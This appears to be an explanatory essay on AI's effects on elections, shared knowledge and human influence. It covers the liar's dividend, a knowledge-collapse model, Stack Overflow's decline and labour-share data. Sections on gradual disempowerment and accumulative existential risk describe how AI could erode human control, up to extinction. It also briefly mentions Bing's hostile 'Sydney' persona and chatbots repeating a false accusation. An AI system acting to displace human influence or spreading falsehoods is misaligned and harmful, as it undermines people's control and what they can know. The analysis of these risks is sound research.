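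### When politicians call real evidence fake

One reply to the sceptics is that the main harm of fakes is the doubt they create, which doesn't depend on persuading anyone. If videos can be forged, a politician caught on a real one can call it a forgery. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the liar's dividend. In August 2024, for example, Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was AI-generated.

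*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) tested whether politicians gain support by dismissing real scandals as misinformation, using five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal, and some groups then read a response in which the politician called the story misinformation. The denial raised support for the politician when the evidence was a written report, but mostly failed when the evidence was a video. It did not lower people's general trust in the media. However, the researchers ran the experiments before convincing AI video was widely available, and participants may have believed the videos because they thought them hard to fake.

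In an earlier experiment, *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (Vaccari and Chadwick, 2020) showed 2,005 people in the UK versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. The clip was more likely to leave viewers uncertain than to deceive them, and those who were uncertain trusted news on social media less.

Warnings about fake content can also make voters doubt real content. Ahmed advises voters to be sceptical of any photo or clip about voting that has no clear source, which is sensible for a single clip. But Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, found that common measures against misinformation also made people less likely to believe true statements. If, for example, 90 of the 100 damaging clips in a campaign are real, a voter who dismisses them all avoids being fooled by ten fakes but also rejects 90 real clips.

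Some propagandists encourage this doubt on purpose. Meduza's *A six-fingered Leonardo DiCaprio and the creature from Ridley Scott’s ‘Alien’* (2026) describes an AI-made video of a six-fingered DiCaprio stuffing a ballot box, which a Telegram channel posted before Russia's elections in September 2026. The voice-over warned that videos of election violations might be AI-generated, which gave viewers a reason to dismiss real evidence before they had seen it. In the American campaign, some of the fake news clips that Graphika found accused Democrats of inventing Russian interference. Viewers who believed those clips would have been more likely to reject the true reports about the Talarico video.

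### What researchers could establish after the vote

By late November, researchers had good evidence about what people made with AI and, in some cases, who made it. They could also say how accurate chatbots were on practical questions and roughly how many adults used them for the election. Bode and Groome report that people asked chatbots for facts much more often than for advice on whom to support, and that basic questions about AI's reliability and effectiveness in elections remained open.

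The Talarico video's effect on votes is hard to measure afterwards. People did not see it at random, and those who follow the accounts that spread it probably vote differently from other Texans. A poll would not help much. If about eight million Texans voted, as in the 2022 midterms, even the high guess of 27,000 votes above would be about 0.3% of the total, while a typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

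There is also no reliable count of how often candidates dismissed real evidence as fake, because counting these cases would require verifying that each piece of evidence was real. Private conversations with campaign chatbots leave no public record.

Companies hold some of the missing data. X could show researchers which accounts saw the video and how many of them later saw a correction. Google and Microsoft could publish how often people asked about Talarico on 20 and 21 October, what the answers were, and when they changed. Researchers could then measure how many people received the false confirmation, even if they never learned how those people voted.

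## An economic model of how AI could erode shared knowledge

Gemini and Copilot repeated the accusation against Talarico because nobody had yet published anything reliable for them to find. Such gaps could become common without any deception if people stopped producing the knowledge that AI draws on. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how that might happen. In the model, accurate advice from AI makes learning less worthwhile, so people learn less and add less to the shared stock of knowledge, which in the worst case disappears.

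This result follows from the model's assumptions, and the paper does not estimate it from data. Social media posts nevertheless presented it as mathematical proof that AI will destroy human knowledge, and cited Daron Acemoglu's share of the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, which was for other work. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, correct that reading and criticise the model in detail.

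### One effort, two kinds of knowledge

A doctor needs general knowledge of how diseases work and specific knowledge of what is wrong with a particular patient. Under the model's assumptions, the specific knowledge is worth nothing without the general knowledge. For example, a list of symptoms is little help to someone who doesn't know what causes them.

People often gain both kinds at once. A software engineer who fixes a rare bug in their own system also learns something other engineers could use. If the engineer posts the solution online, nearly all the benefit goes to strangers. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore assume that people learn for the personal benefit and ignore the shared one.

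The AI in the model gives personal advice, such as how to fix a particular bug or which investments suit a particular saver. This advice replaces the part of learning that people were willing to work for. In the basic version of the model, the AI adds nothing to general knowledge.

### The equations

Each person tries to guess two hidden numbers, one that is the same for everyone and one that describes their own situation. A guess is right if it falls within one unit of the truth. The model measures knowledge by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of the error. A person's expected payoff is

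$$U = \Delta_G\,G(X) + \Delta_X\,G(X)\,G(Y) - \frac{e^{\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

Their knowledge of their own situation comes from what they knew already, their own effort and the AI:

$$Y = \frac{1}{\sigma^2} + \lambda_I e + \tau_A$$

The common stock of knowledge changes from one period to the next according to

$$\frac{1}{X_{t+1}} = \frac{1}{X_t + \lambda_G I e_t} + \Sigma^2$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
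| $U$ | A person's expected payoff |
| $X$, $X_t$ | Precision of general knowledge, the common stock (in period $t$) |
| $Y$ | Precision of a person's knowledge of their own situation |
| $G(\cdot)$ | Chance that a guess of a given precision is right |
| $\Delta_G$ | Value of getting only the general part right |
| $\Delta_X$ | Extra value of getting both parts right |
| $e$, $e_t$ | Each person's effort to learn (in period $t$) |
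| $\alpha$ | How steeply the cost of effort rises (always above 1) |
| $\sigma^2$ | How much people's situations vary |
| $\lambda_I$, $\lambda_G$ | Precision that a unit of effort adds to personal and to general knowledge |
| $\tau_A$ | Precision of the AI's advice |
| $I$ | Number of people who pool what they learn |
| $\Sigma^2$ | How fast the world changes and makes old knowledge out of date |

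People increase their effort until a little more of it would cost as much as it brings in:

$$\Delta_X\,G(X)\,\lambda_I\,g(Y) = e^{\alpha-1}$$

Here $g(Y)$ is the amount by which a little more precision raises the chance of a right guess. A larger common stock $X$ makes the left side bigger, so people learn more. Better advice from AI raises $Y$, which makes $g(Y)$ fall quickly. If precision rises from 1 to 4, the chance of a right guess rises from 68% to 95%, but a further small gain in precision then raises that chance by only about a ninth as much as before. The contribution to general knowledge, $\lambda_G$, does not appear in this equation because nobody takes it into account when deciding how much to learn.

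### A simplified illustration

The following example keeps the model's logic but not its exact mathematics, and its figures are invented. Each year, a community's stock of knowledge loses 10% as the world changes, and each learner adds 0.1 units. With 100 learners, the stock settles at 100 units, where the ten units they add each year equal the ten lost. With 20 learners, it settles at 20 units.

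Now add the feedback loop, in which a smaller stock makes learning pay less. Suppose that 100 people could learn, and that the number who do is

$$N = \frac{100K^2}{K^2 + c^2}$$

where $K$ is the stock and $c$ is the stock at which half of them find learning worthwhile. Let $c$ be 40. At a stock of 30, 36 people learn and add 3.6 units, while the stock loses 3, so it grows. At a stock of 15, about 12 people learn and add 1.2 units, while the stock loses 1.5. It shrinks, which discourages more people, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. The threshold is 20. From anywhere above that, the stock ends up at 80.

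Better advice raises $c$, because people who can ask an AI need a stronger reason to learn for themselves:

| Advice from AI | $c$ | Threshold | Long-run stock if it starts above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 10 | 90 |
| Moderate | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| Good | 48 | 36 | 64 |
| Very good | 52 | None | 0 from any start |

As advice improves, the long-run stock falls and the threshold rises until they meet at 50. Any further improvement means the stock eventually falls to zero. But if the stock stood at 64 when very good advice arrived, it would take nearly 60 years to fall to 50, so a community could be heading for collapse for decades with few visible signs.

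### When the full model collapses

The full model has a threshold of this kind only if people cut their effort sharply when the reward for learning falls. The elasticity of effort, $1/(\alpha-1)$, measures this response. It is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when the reward falls by 1%. The critical value is four, at which a 10% cut in the reward reduces effort by about 34%.

Above four, the outcome depends on where the stock starts, until advice passes a certain accuracy, beyond which the stock collapses from any starting point. Below four, there is no trap, and the stock shrinks as advice improves but approaches zero only if accuracy increases without limit.

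A responsiveness of four is a demanding condition, because it means people learn about a third less when the benefit of learning falls by 10%. A surgeon is unlikely to cut back that much, but a volunteer who answers programming questions in the evening might. Kallel and El Louadi call the responsiveness of effort the model's most important unknown, and nobody has measured it.

### How everyone can gain today while the whole loses

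More accurate advice directly helps people judge their own situations, but over time it reduces the stock of general knowledge. Each further gain in accuracy helps less as advice approaches perfection, while each further loss of general knowledge does more harm once little is left. In the model, welfare therefore rises with accuracy up to a point and then falls.

The illustration can show this if the stock is also read as the percentage chance that people have the general part of a decision right. The accuracy figures below are invented too, and the stock starts at 90:

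| Advice from AI | Right about own situation | Right decisions at first | Right decisions in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| Moderate | 80% | 72% | 64% |
| Good | 90% | 81% | 58% |
| Very good | 95% | 86% | 0% |

People choosing for themselves would always pick the best advice, because it gives them the most right decisions today and one person's refusal would do almost nothing to preserve the stock of shared knowledge. Suppose that relying on AI saves a person €80 a year in effort, and that each person's learning is worth €1 a year to each of the 100 people in the community. Anyone who stops learning gains €80 and loses €1 from their own choice, but if all 100 stop, each gains €80 and loses €100. In the model, each generation lives for only one period, so the people who save the effort never see the loss.

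The damage comes from the learning that people no longer do, so no product is at fault. Every answer may be correct, and a company that made its AI more accurate would be doing what customers and safety testers want. An auditor could look for an error shared by ten employers that use the same screening tool, but would find nothing wrong with the AI's advice here.

### Pooling human knowledge

Better pooling of what people learn always raises welfare in the model. The same effort adds more to the common stock, and a larger stock makes further learning more worthwhile. If better pooling raised each learner's contribution in the illustration from 0.1 to 0.11 units, the stock under very good advice would settle at about 73 instead of vanishing, provided it started above about 37. But in a large community, each tenfold increase in the number of people who pool their knowledge raises the accuracy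 of advice at which the stock collapses by only the same fixed amount.

AI could do the pooling itself, by collecting what people write and giving everyone a summary. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds that this can backfire. In its model, people form beliefs by listening to one another and to an AI trained on everyone's beliefs. If the AI updates quickly, it soon learns from opinions that it helped to form, and it amplifies the views of whichever group already dominates. When the AI updates this quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves what people believe. Using several specialised sources, each covering its own subject or community, improves people's beliefs, and replacing those sources with one general AI makes people worse informed about at least one subject. The claim that pooling always helps is therefore safest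 when limited to what people found out independently.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar also consider a harsher remedy, deliberately making AI advice less accurate. A regulator would first suspend personal advice while people rebuilt the stock, then allow it again with a permanent cap on its accuracy. A cap alone may not be enough. In the illustration, if the stock has fallen to 30, limiting AI to good advice leaves the stock below the threshold of 36, so it keeps falling. With no advice, the threshold is 10 and the stock recovers.

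Kallel and El Louadi doubt that any government could do this. No company wants to degrade its own product, and a country that leads in AI has little reason to agree to a worldwide cap. A moral objection is that the cap would have doctors give today's patients worse advice to prevent a loss whose size nobody has estimated. Fetzer, in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, accepts the danger but prefers public institutions that reward people for checking and replicating claims, work that markets pay for poorly.

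### People who would keep contributing

In the model, everyone is identical and lives for only one period. Robbins argues in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that this leaves out the people most likely to prevent a collapse. In every human society studied, about a third of adult women are past childbearing age, and they still work and help raise the young. Experienced doctors, editors and teachers similarly pass on knowledge. They do so for the sake of their pupils or their reputation, so AI advice does not remove their reason to contribute.

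Robbins is right that such people change the result. If the illustration included five of them, each contributing 0.1 units a year whatever happens, the stock under very good advice would settle at about 68, provided it started above about 30. Even from a lower start, it would never fall to zero. But if advice improved further and raised $c$ to 60, the stock would settle at about 6 from any starting point, which a community that once had a stock of 90 would hardly distinguish from zero.

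The argument also depends on experienced people staying. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a University of Auckland study by Kenny Ching, who followed 24,304 contributors to Stack Overflow, the main public question-and-answer site for programmers, over 17 months. Contributors with high reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate, and generative AI appeared to speed up their withdrawal. A volunteer who contributes for recognition may lose interest when readers go elsewhere, whereas a professor or senior doctor has a salary as a reason to stay.

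The model also assumes that people learn only because it is useful. Some learn out of curiosity, and others to get a licence or avoid lawsuits. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) accepts that, in professions with mandatory training, AI would erode collective knowledge without eliminating it. The risk would then be greatest in fields where volunteers do the work and need no qualifications.

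People might also return to learning when the advice starts to fail. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) discusses Rogers' paradox, a result from the study of cultural evolution. Copying others takes little effort, but it may leave a population no better off on average, because people copy until too few are left to notice that the world has changed. In related models with AI, people avoid this outcome if they relearn something for themselves when copied advice fails. That works for a programmer whose code crashes, but less well for a voter, who may never discover that an answer was wrong.

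### AI that adds to general knowledge

The assumption that AI contributes nothing to general knowledge is now false in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. Anyone can now build on that result. Kallel and El Louadi make the same point about biology, where the AI system AlphaFold has predicted protein shapes for all researchers to use.

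Acemoglu and colleagues foresaw this exception. In an extension of the model, AI adds a fixed amount to general knowledge each period, which keeps the stock from falling to zero, as Robbins's experienced people do, but more accurate personal advice still shrinks it. Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to produce real discoveries where a machine can check the answer, as in games and formal proofs, and to be less reliable where checking is slow or expensive.

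Mathematics is also unusual because a theorem stays true. In the model's terms, $\Sigma^2$ is close to zero for mathematics, so even a small flow of discoveries keeps adding to the stock of knowledge. Knowledge of which drug a hospital has run out of, or what a council decided last night, goes out of date quickly, and no proof checker can supply it. The discoveries of 2026 are strong evidence against a general collapse of human knowledge, but we can infer little from them about the local and current facts that public argument depends on.

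AI may also make it easier for people to share what they learn. A doctor with an unusual case could have an AI turn the notes into a publishable report in minutes. Kallel and El Louadi point out that this could enlarge the stock of shared knowledge even if people made less effort overall. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) models a different danger, in which AI gets worse as it trains on its own output. People can end up worse off than before AI in that model too.

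### The decline of Stack Overflow

The best measurements of the mechanism come from programming. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, gives the number of new questions on the site:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (release of ChatGPT) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

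The count for a single month varies with the date of the query, but the trend is not in doubt. For example, PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) has a higher figure for that month than the 1,175 that Cornelißen found later.

The number of questions on Stack Overflow had already fallen by 47% before ChatGPT's release, so AI did not start the decline. Many programmers blame moderators who closed beginners' questions. After the release, the number of questions fell by 99% from that lower level in under four years. The share of developers who used AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

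Better evidence of cause comes from an earlier study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which Kallel and El Louadi cite. It found that activity fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar platforms and to places where access to ChatGPT was restricted.

Stack Overflow says its critics "confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge" (quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow*, 2026). That is true of the archive, which is still online, but it will become outdated if nothing is added. At the 10% annual loss in the illustration, it would lose half its value in less than seven years. The real rate is unknown, and is probably lower for a programming language that rarely changes than for a tool with a new version every month.

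Programmers may also be solving as many problems as before, but in private conversations with AI. Kallel and El Louadi consider this the hardest question to settle, because the figures for one public site look the same whether knowledge is disappearing or moving elsewhere. If it is moving into private conversations, other programmers can no longer see each answer, correct it or note that it doesn't work in a newer version. An AI company may be able to learn from its users' conversations, but the public and the company's rivals cannot.

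People can also put the effort that AI saves them into harder problems. Kallel and El Louadi note that studies of customer support and professional writing have found that people work faster with AI, but those studies do not measure what people did with the time they saved. If they used it to publish more of what they know, the model's central mechanism would fail.

### Wikipedia and the news

The evidence from Wikipedia is similar but more limited. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar cite a 2025 study which found that people read and wrote fewer articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported in *New User Trends on Wikipedia* that human page views had fallen by roughly 8% from a year earlier. It blamed AI and search engines that answer questions directly, as well as social media. The loss of readers matters because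 Wikipedia recruits its editors from among them.

News sites lose readers in a similar way. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 for *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*. Participants clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of searches with an AI summary and 15% of searches without one. Part of the gap may come from the kinds of question that produce a summary. The mechanism differs from the model's because reporters are paid. A newspaper that loses visitors loses income, and may then not send a reporter to a council meeting that people later ask the AI about.

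Kallel and El Louadi say the model's most distinctive prediction is that AI's own answers will get worse once the knowledge behind them has declined. News would be a good place to look for this effect. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters assess about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with sources, and a major inaccuracy in 20%. These assistants have changed a great deal since then, so the percentages are a poor guide to their present accuracy.

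The BBC's results had improved somewhat since its first test a few months earlier. This is the opposite of the prediction that answers will get worse, but a few months is far too short to test it. Better models could also hide a decline in reporting for years, because they would make fewer mistakes with the articles that still exist. A fairer test would compare the same AI's answers about towns that have lost their newspaper with its answers about similar towns that have kept one, and repeat the comparison every year.

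## The argument that people could lose influence gradually

In the model of knowledge collapse, each person makes sensible choices, but together those choices deprive everyone of something they need. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this reasoning to the economy, the state and culture. They argue that all three have served people partly because they needed people's work, taxes and participation. If AI removes that need, people could lose influence without anyone planning it, whereas a coup requires someone who wants power. They base their case on history and incentives, and offer no experiment or estimate of probability. Two American economic trends look like early signs of this, but both have other explanations.

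### Why institutions have needed people

People influence the economy and the state deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think people's everyday work and spending matter more, though this influence is less visible. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and the customer has money because an employer needs their work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, so businesses mostly produce what people want. If AI did most of the work, money would no longer reach people mainly through wages, and businesses would have less reason to produce for them.

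Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The need for skilled workers and willing soldiers has encouraged rulers to open schools and extend political rights. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its police, so it can't mistreat them too badly.

The paper defines culture broadly to include beliefs, customs and media. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and converse could keep harmful ideas in circulation without relying on people. The paper's early example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then take on the character after a few lines of prompting.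 However, people did much of that spreading, so Sydney is a weak example of culture spreading without them.

Competition would push each of these areas towards AI. A company whose staff check every decision may lose customers to a faster one whose staff do not. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people but not for software. Young people who expect AI to take over an occupation have less reason to train for it, so employers have fewer people to hire and more reason to buy AI.

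Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may live better than they do now, but they control a shrinking part of the economy and have little say in public decisions. In the absolute form, people can no longer get necessities, for instance because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could end in human extinction. That step is the most speculative, because governments everywhere would have to keep failing to protect people after the damage had become obvious.

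### From wages to public opinion and back

The areas could also weaken one another. An invented country shows how this might start with wages. It taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%, and AI makes it richer while halving what workers earn:

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 150 |
| Wages | 60 | 30 |
| Profits | 40 | 120 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 9 |
| Tax from profits | 8 | 24 |
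| Share of tax that comes from wages | 69% | 27% |
| Extra tax if wages rise by 10% | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Extra tax if profits rise by 10% | 0.8 | 2.4 |

The government's revenue rises from 26 to 33, so there is no budget crisis to alert it to a problem. But its incentives have reversed. Before AI, raising wages by a tenth brought in more than twice as much tax as raising profits by a tenth, and afterwards it brings in less than half as much. A finance minister choosing between technical colleges and cheap electricity for data centres now has a financial reason to choose the electricity.

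Political influence then shifts from workers to the companies that pay most of the tax. These companies can threaten to move abroad, and they have more money for lobbyists. Workers lose leverage because a strike does little harm to an employer that can use AI instead.

The companies can then use their wealth to influence public opinion through advertising and the media they own. Kulveit and colleagues note that most of the largest social media sites already belong to companies that invest heavily in advanced AI. If voters come to believe that replacing workers is inevitable or good for them, they will elect representatives who keep taxes on AI low. The loop then repeats as companies replace more workers and wages fall again.

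Protecting people in one area can leave them exposed in another. If voters won a universal basic income, they could pay their bills, but people who used to fund the government would now depend on its money, and officials could threaten to withhold it. In the Netherlands, parents lost their benefits over a missing signature, which shows how much power an agency has over people who rely on its payments.

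A feedback loop does not have to run out of control, however. Suppose that each one-point fall in workers' share of income leads, after one pass through the loop, to a further fall of $g$ points. If $g$ is below 1, an initial one-point fall leads to a total fall of $1/(1-g)$ points, which is two points if $g$ is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. If $g$ is 1 or more, the fall continues until something else stops it. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons for every link in the loop but do not estimate how strong any of them is. They make a good case that the pressure exists, but a much weaker one that it would take away nearly all of people's influence.

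### How smaller harms could end in collapse

People might lose influence in a world that stays orderly and rich. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a different gradual process, one that ends in sudden collapse. An existential catastrophe kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. It is accumulative if a series of lesser harms weakens society until it cannot recover from a shock it would once have survived. Most writing on AI existential risk instead describes a decisive catastrophe, a single abrupt event such as a superintelligent system pursuing a harmful goal.

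Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, and people keep their opinions to themselves because they are constantly watched. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash and riots follow. Governments can't restore order because people no longer believe official information, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

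The harms in the story affect rights, power and shared reality, and each removes something that people would need in an emergency. Together, they can make a lasting breakdown much more likely. Suppose a blackout causes such a breakdown only if five independent safeguards, such as household savings, trusted news and working courts, all fail. If each fails one time in ten, all five fail together in one blackout in 100,000. If smaller harms raise each failure rate to three in ten, all five fail together in about one blackout in 410, which is 243 times as often. As with the hiring tools, a shared cause, such as general distrust, would make all five even more likely to fail together.

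One objection is that humanity has survived the collapse of many civilisations. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can reach every country, but most societies recovered, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh accepts that the thresholds are unknown and proposes a network of bodies that watch separate sectors and share data, as financial regulators do, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI.

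### Labour's share of US income

Some of the data that Kulveit and colleagues would want already exist. Labour's share is the part of income that workers receive as pay and benefits, as opposed to the part that owners receive as profit, rent or interest. The official US series for businesses outside farming reached a record low in 2026, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* records. Earlier figures come from Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, and Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*:

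| Period | Labour's share |
|---|---|
| Late 1960 (highest since 1947) | 66.2% |
| Early 2000 | 63.9% |
| Most of the time since 2010 | about 54–57% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% |

Workers' share of income across the whole economy has also fallen. Pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

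AI cannot explain most of this decline. Labour's share fell by about 11 points between early 2000 and the middle of 2026. It had already fallen to between 54% and 57% when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so roughly seven to ten of those points were lost before then. On the official business measure, the share had been falling for two decades before Kulveit and colleagues wrote, which weakens one of their premises, that labour's share of the US economy has been stable at around 60% for over a century.

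Phillips attributes the recent fall in labour's share partly to workers' weaker bargaining position over the last five years. Labour's share can also fall without anyone losing pay. If workers receive $53 of every $100 and the other $47 grows by 9% while wages stay the same, labour's share drops to 50.8%. Something like this may have happened in the second quarter of 2026, when corporate profits rose by 9% in three months, according to Crosby. AI could have contributed by making technology companies more profitable, even where it replaced no workers.

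Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November that there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers so far and some evidence that AI was adding jobs. But Barr warned that a few winning companies could collect most of the gains and push labour's share down further, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). Barr thought this would depend on whether competition makes AI cheap and available to everyone.

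### The missing white-collar jobs

The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if their number had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) takes this estimate from a report by two research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. The report finds that the shortfall comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

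About 700,000 of the missing jobs disappeared after April 2023. The other 800,000 are jobs that employers would have added if the earlier trend had continued, so more than half of the shortfall depends on the choice of trend. White-collar employment began to fall only five months after ChatGPT's release, when few companies could have reorganised their offices around it. The timing also fits other causes, and the report itself mentions higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

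Entry-level vacancies are better evidence of an effect from AI, because industries that use AI widely can be compared with the economy as a whole. In those industries, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while in the whole economy it hardly changed. The gap is small, and those industries may differ in other ways, but it is what one would expect if AI were taking over routine junior work. It also fits the loss of training that Kulveit and colleagues predict, since people who never get a first job can't become the experienced staff who might later check an AI's work.

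### What the figures do not yet show

If the argument is right, employers will eventually need less human work overall, governments will rely less on taxes from wages, and officials will then listen less to citizens. The 2026 figures do not show any of these changes. US white-collar work lost 700,000 jobs, but the rest of the economy added 4.4 million, so total employment grew by 3.7 million. The income figures do not cover who paid taxes or whose wishes Congress followed.

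The political evidence suggests that people have not lost their influence over AI, because voters can still punish politicians over it. Reuters reports that a backlash against the rapid construction of AI infrastructure partly decided the November midterm elections. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Nothing in the American data comes close to meeting the second condition.

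But healthy economic figures would not refute the argument either. In a simple projection that Kulveit and colleagues include, wages rise for years as AI makes workers more productive, then collapse shortly before AI can do every task. Wage data alone therefore can't show whether the argument is right early enough to be useful.

### Slow adoption and institutions that adapt

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to change society profoundly but over decades, as electricity and the internet did. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, making useful products, and diffusion, in which people adopt the products and organisations adapt to them. Diffusion is usually the slowest part. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to reorganise work around it. A Carnegie Endowment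 chart of the jobs debate places Narayanan and Kapoor among those who expect that AI will need more than ten years to do many work tasks reliably and that workers will move into supervising it.

If they are right, voters would have several elections in which to respond, and courts and unions would have many years. Past technology also gives reason for hope, since people became far richer as machines took over much farm and factory work. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consultancy McKinsey, projects that the US could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces. However, about 11 million workers might have to change occupation, and only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining.

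Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the harder ones. A calculator did the arithmetic, but someone still had to decide what to calculate. AI may be able to do the new jobs as well as the old ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that a capable enough system could speed up its own adoption by learning on the job and solving the problems that delay it. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 suggest that AI's abilities can grow much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison implies, but AI can produce a proof without the agreement of hospitals, regulators and workers, which its adoption elsewhere may require.

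Slow adoption only partly answers an argument about gradual change. Extra decades help if people use them to keep control of important decisions, but not if people delegate a little more each year, for reasons that make sense at the time, and never reverse it. Supervision can also become a formality, as it may for the Shanghai prosecutors who must justify any departure from their software's advice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that people may lose work to teams of people and AI before they lose it to AI alone. Such teams could outcompete others by working faster, even if their output no longer reflected the values of the people in them.

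*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes a different criticism, that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh both describe feedback that makes matters worse but largely ignore feedback that would slow the process down. People who lose out tend to organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Professionals whom AI displaces may be better placed to organise than the textile workers were. Resistance lowers $g$ in the earlier formula, and the midterm backlash is some evidence that this is happening.

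Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to weaken resistance, because a country that limits AI may fall behind one that does not. They also think AI could let police prevent protest. The study of Chinese facial recognition found a limited effect of that kind, which gives their concern some support but is far from enough to rule out successful resistance.

### Votes and property that do not depend on work

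Most pensioners do no paid work, yet they vote in large numbers and governments are reluctant to cut their pensions. This counts against the idea that people must be economically useful to have influence. But pensioners live alongside a working majority, under a state that human officials and soldiers still run. Their example shows that a vote can protect a minority who do not work, but not that it would protect people if nobody worked.

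The oil-rich countries whose governments became less accountable are a closer comparison, and Kulveit and colleagues cite them too. Norway, an important exception, was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Perhaps strong institutions survive a change in who pays for them. But AI might replace workers, judges or soldiers, which Norway's oil did not do.

Property could protect people too, since anyone who owns shares in AI companies benefits when those companies replace workers. But Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landowners began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to manufacturers. Similarly, if a family's savings grow by 5% a year while the economy grows by 20%, the savings will be 63% larger after ten years but almost three-quarters smaller relative to the economy. A fund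 that owned part of every company would avoid this, provided the family did not have to live on the returns. Many families own too little to be protected this way unless the government gives them a stake.

### Cheap expertise for citizens

AI may also strengthen people directly. Page (2026) argues in *AI and democracy* that officials and companies have long had an advantage because expertise is expensive. A citizen with a good AI model can check a minister's claim against the evidence and what the minister said last year. In 2016, activists in Brazil started a project whose software, Rosie, searches politicians' expense claims and publishes the suspicious items. Few volunteers would have time to read all the claims.

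Page also cites an experiment with about 3,000 people in which those who used AI to research political questions became better informed and better at telling true claims from false ones. People who used an ordinary internet search made similar gains, so the experiment shows that AI can inform citizens, but not that it does so better than search.

People also need more than knowledge to have influence. With today's AI, a Dutch parent could have worked out which document was missing and written an excellent appeal. But the judges already knew how much the policy harmed parents and still did not protect them. Expertise helps most where a court, an employer or a voter is willing to act on it. Kulveit and colleagues fear that institutions will lose their reasons to act, and informing citizens better would not by itself restore those reasons.

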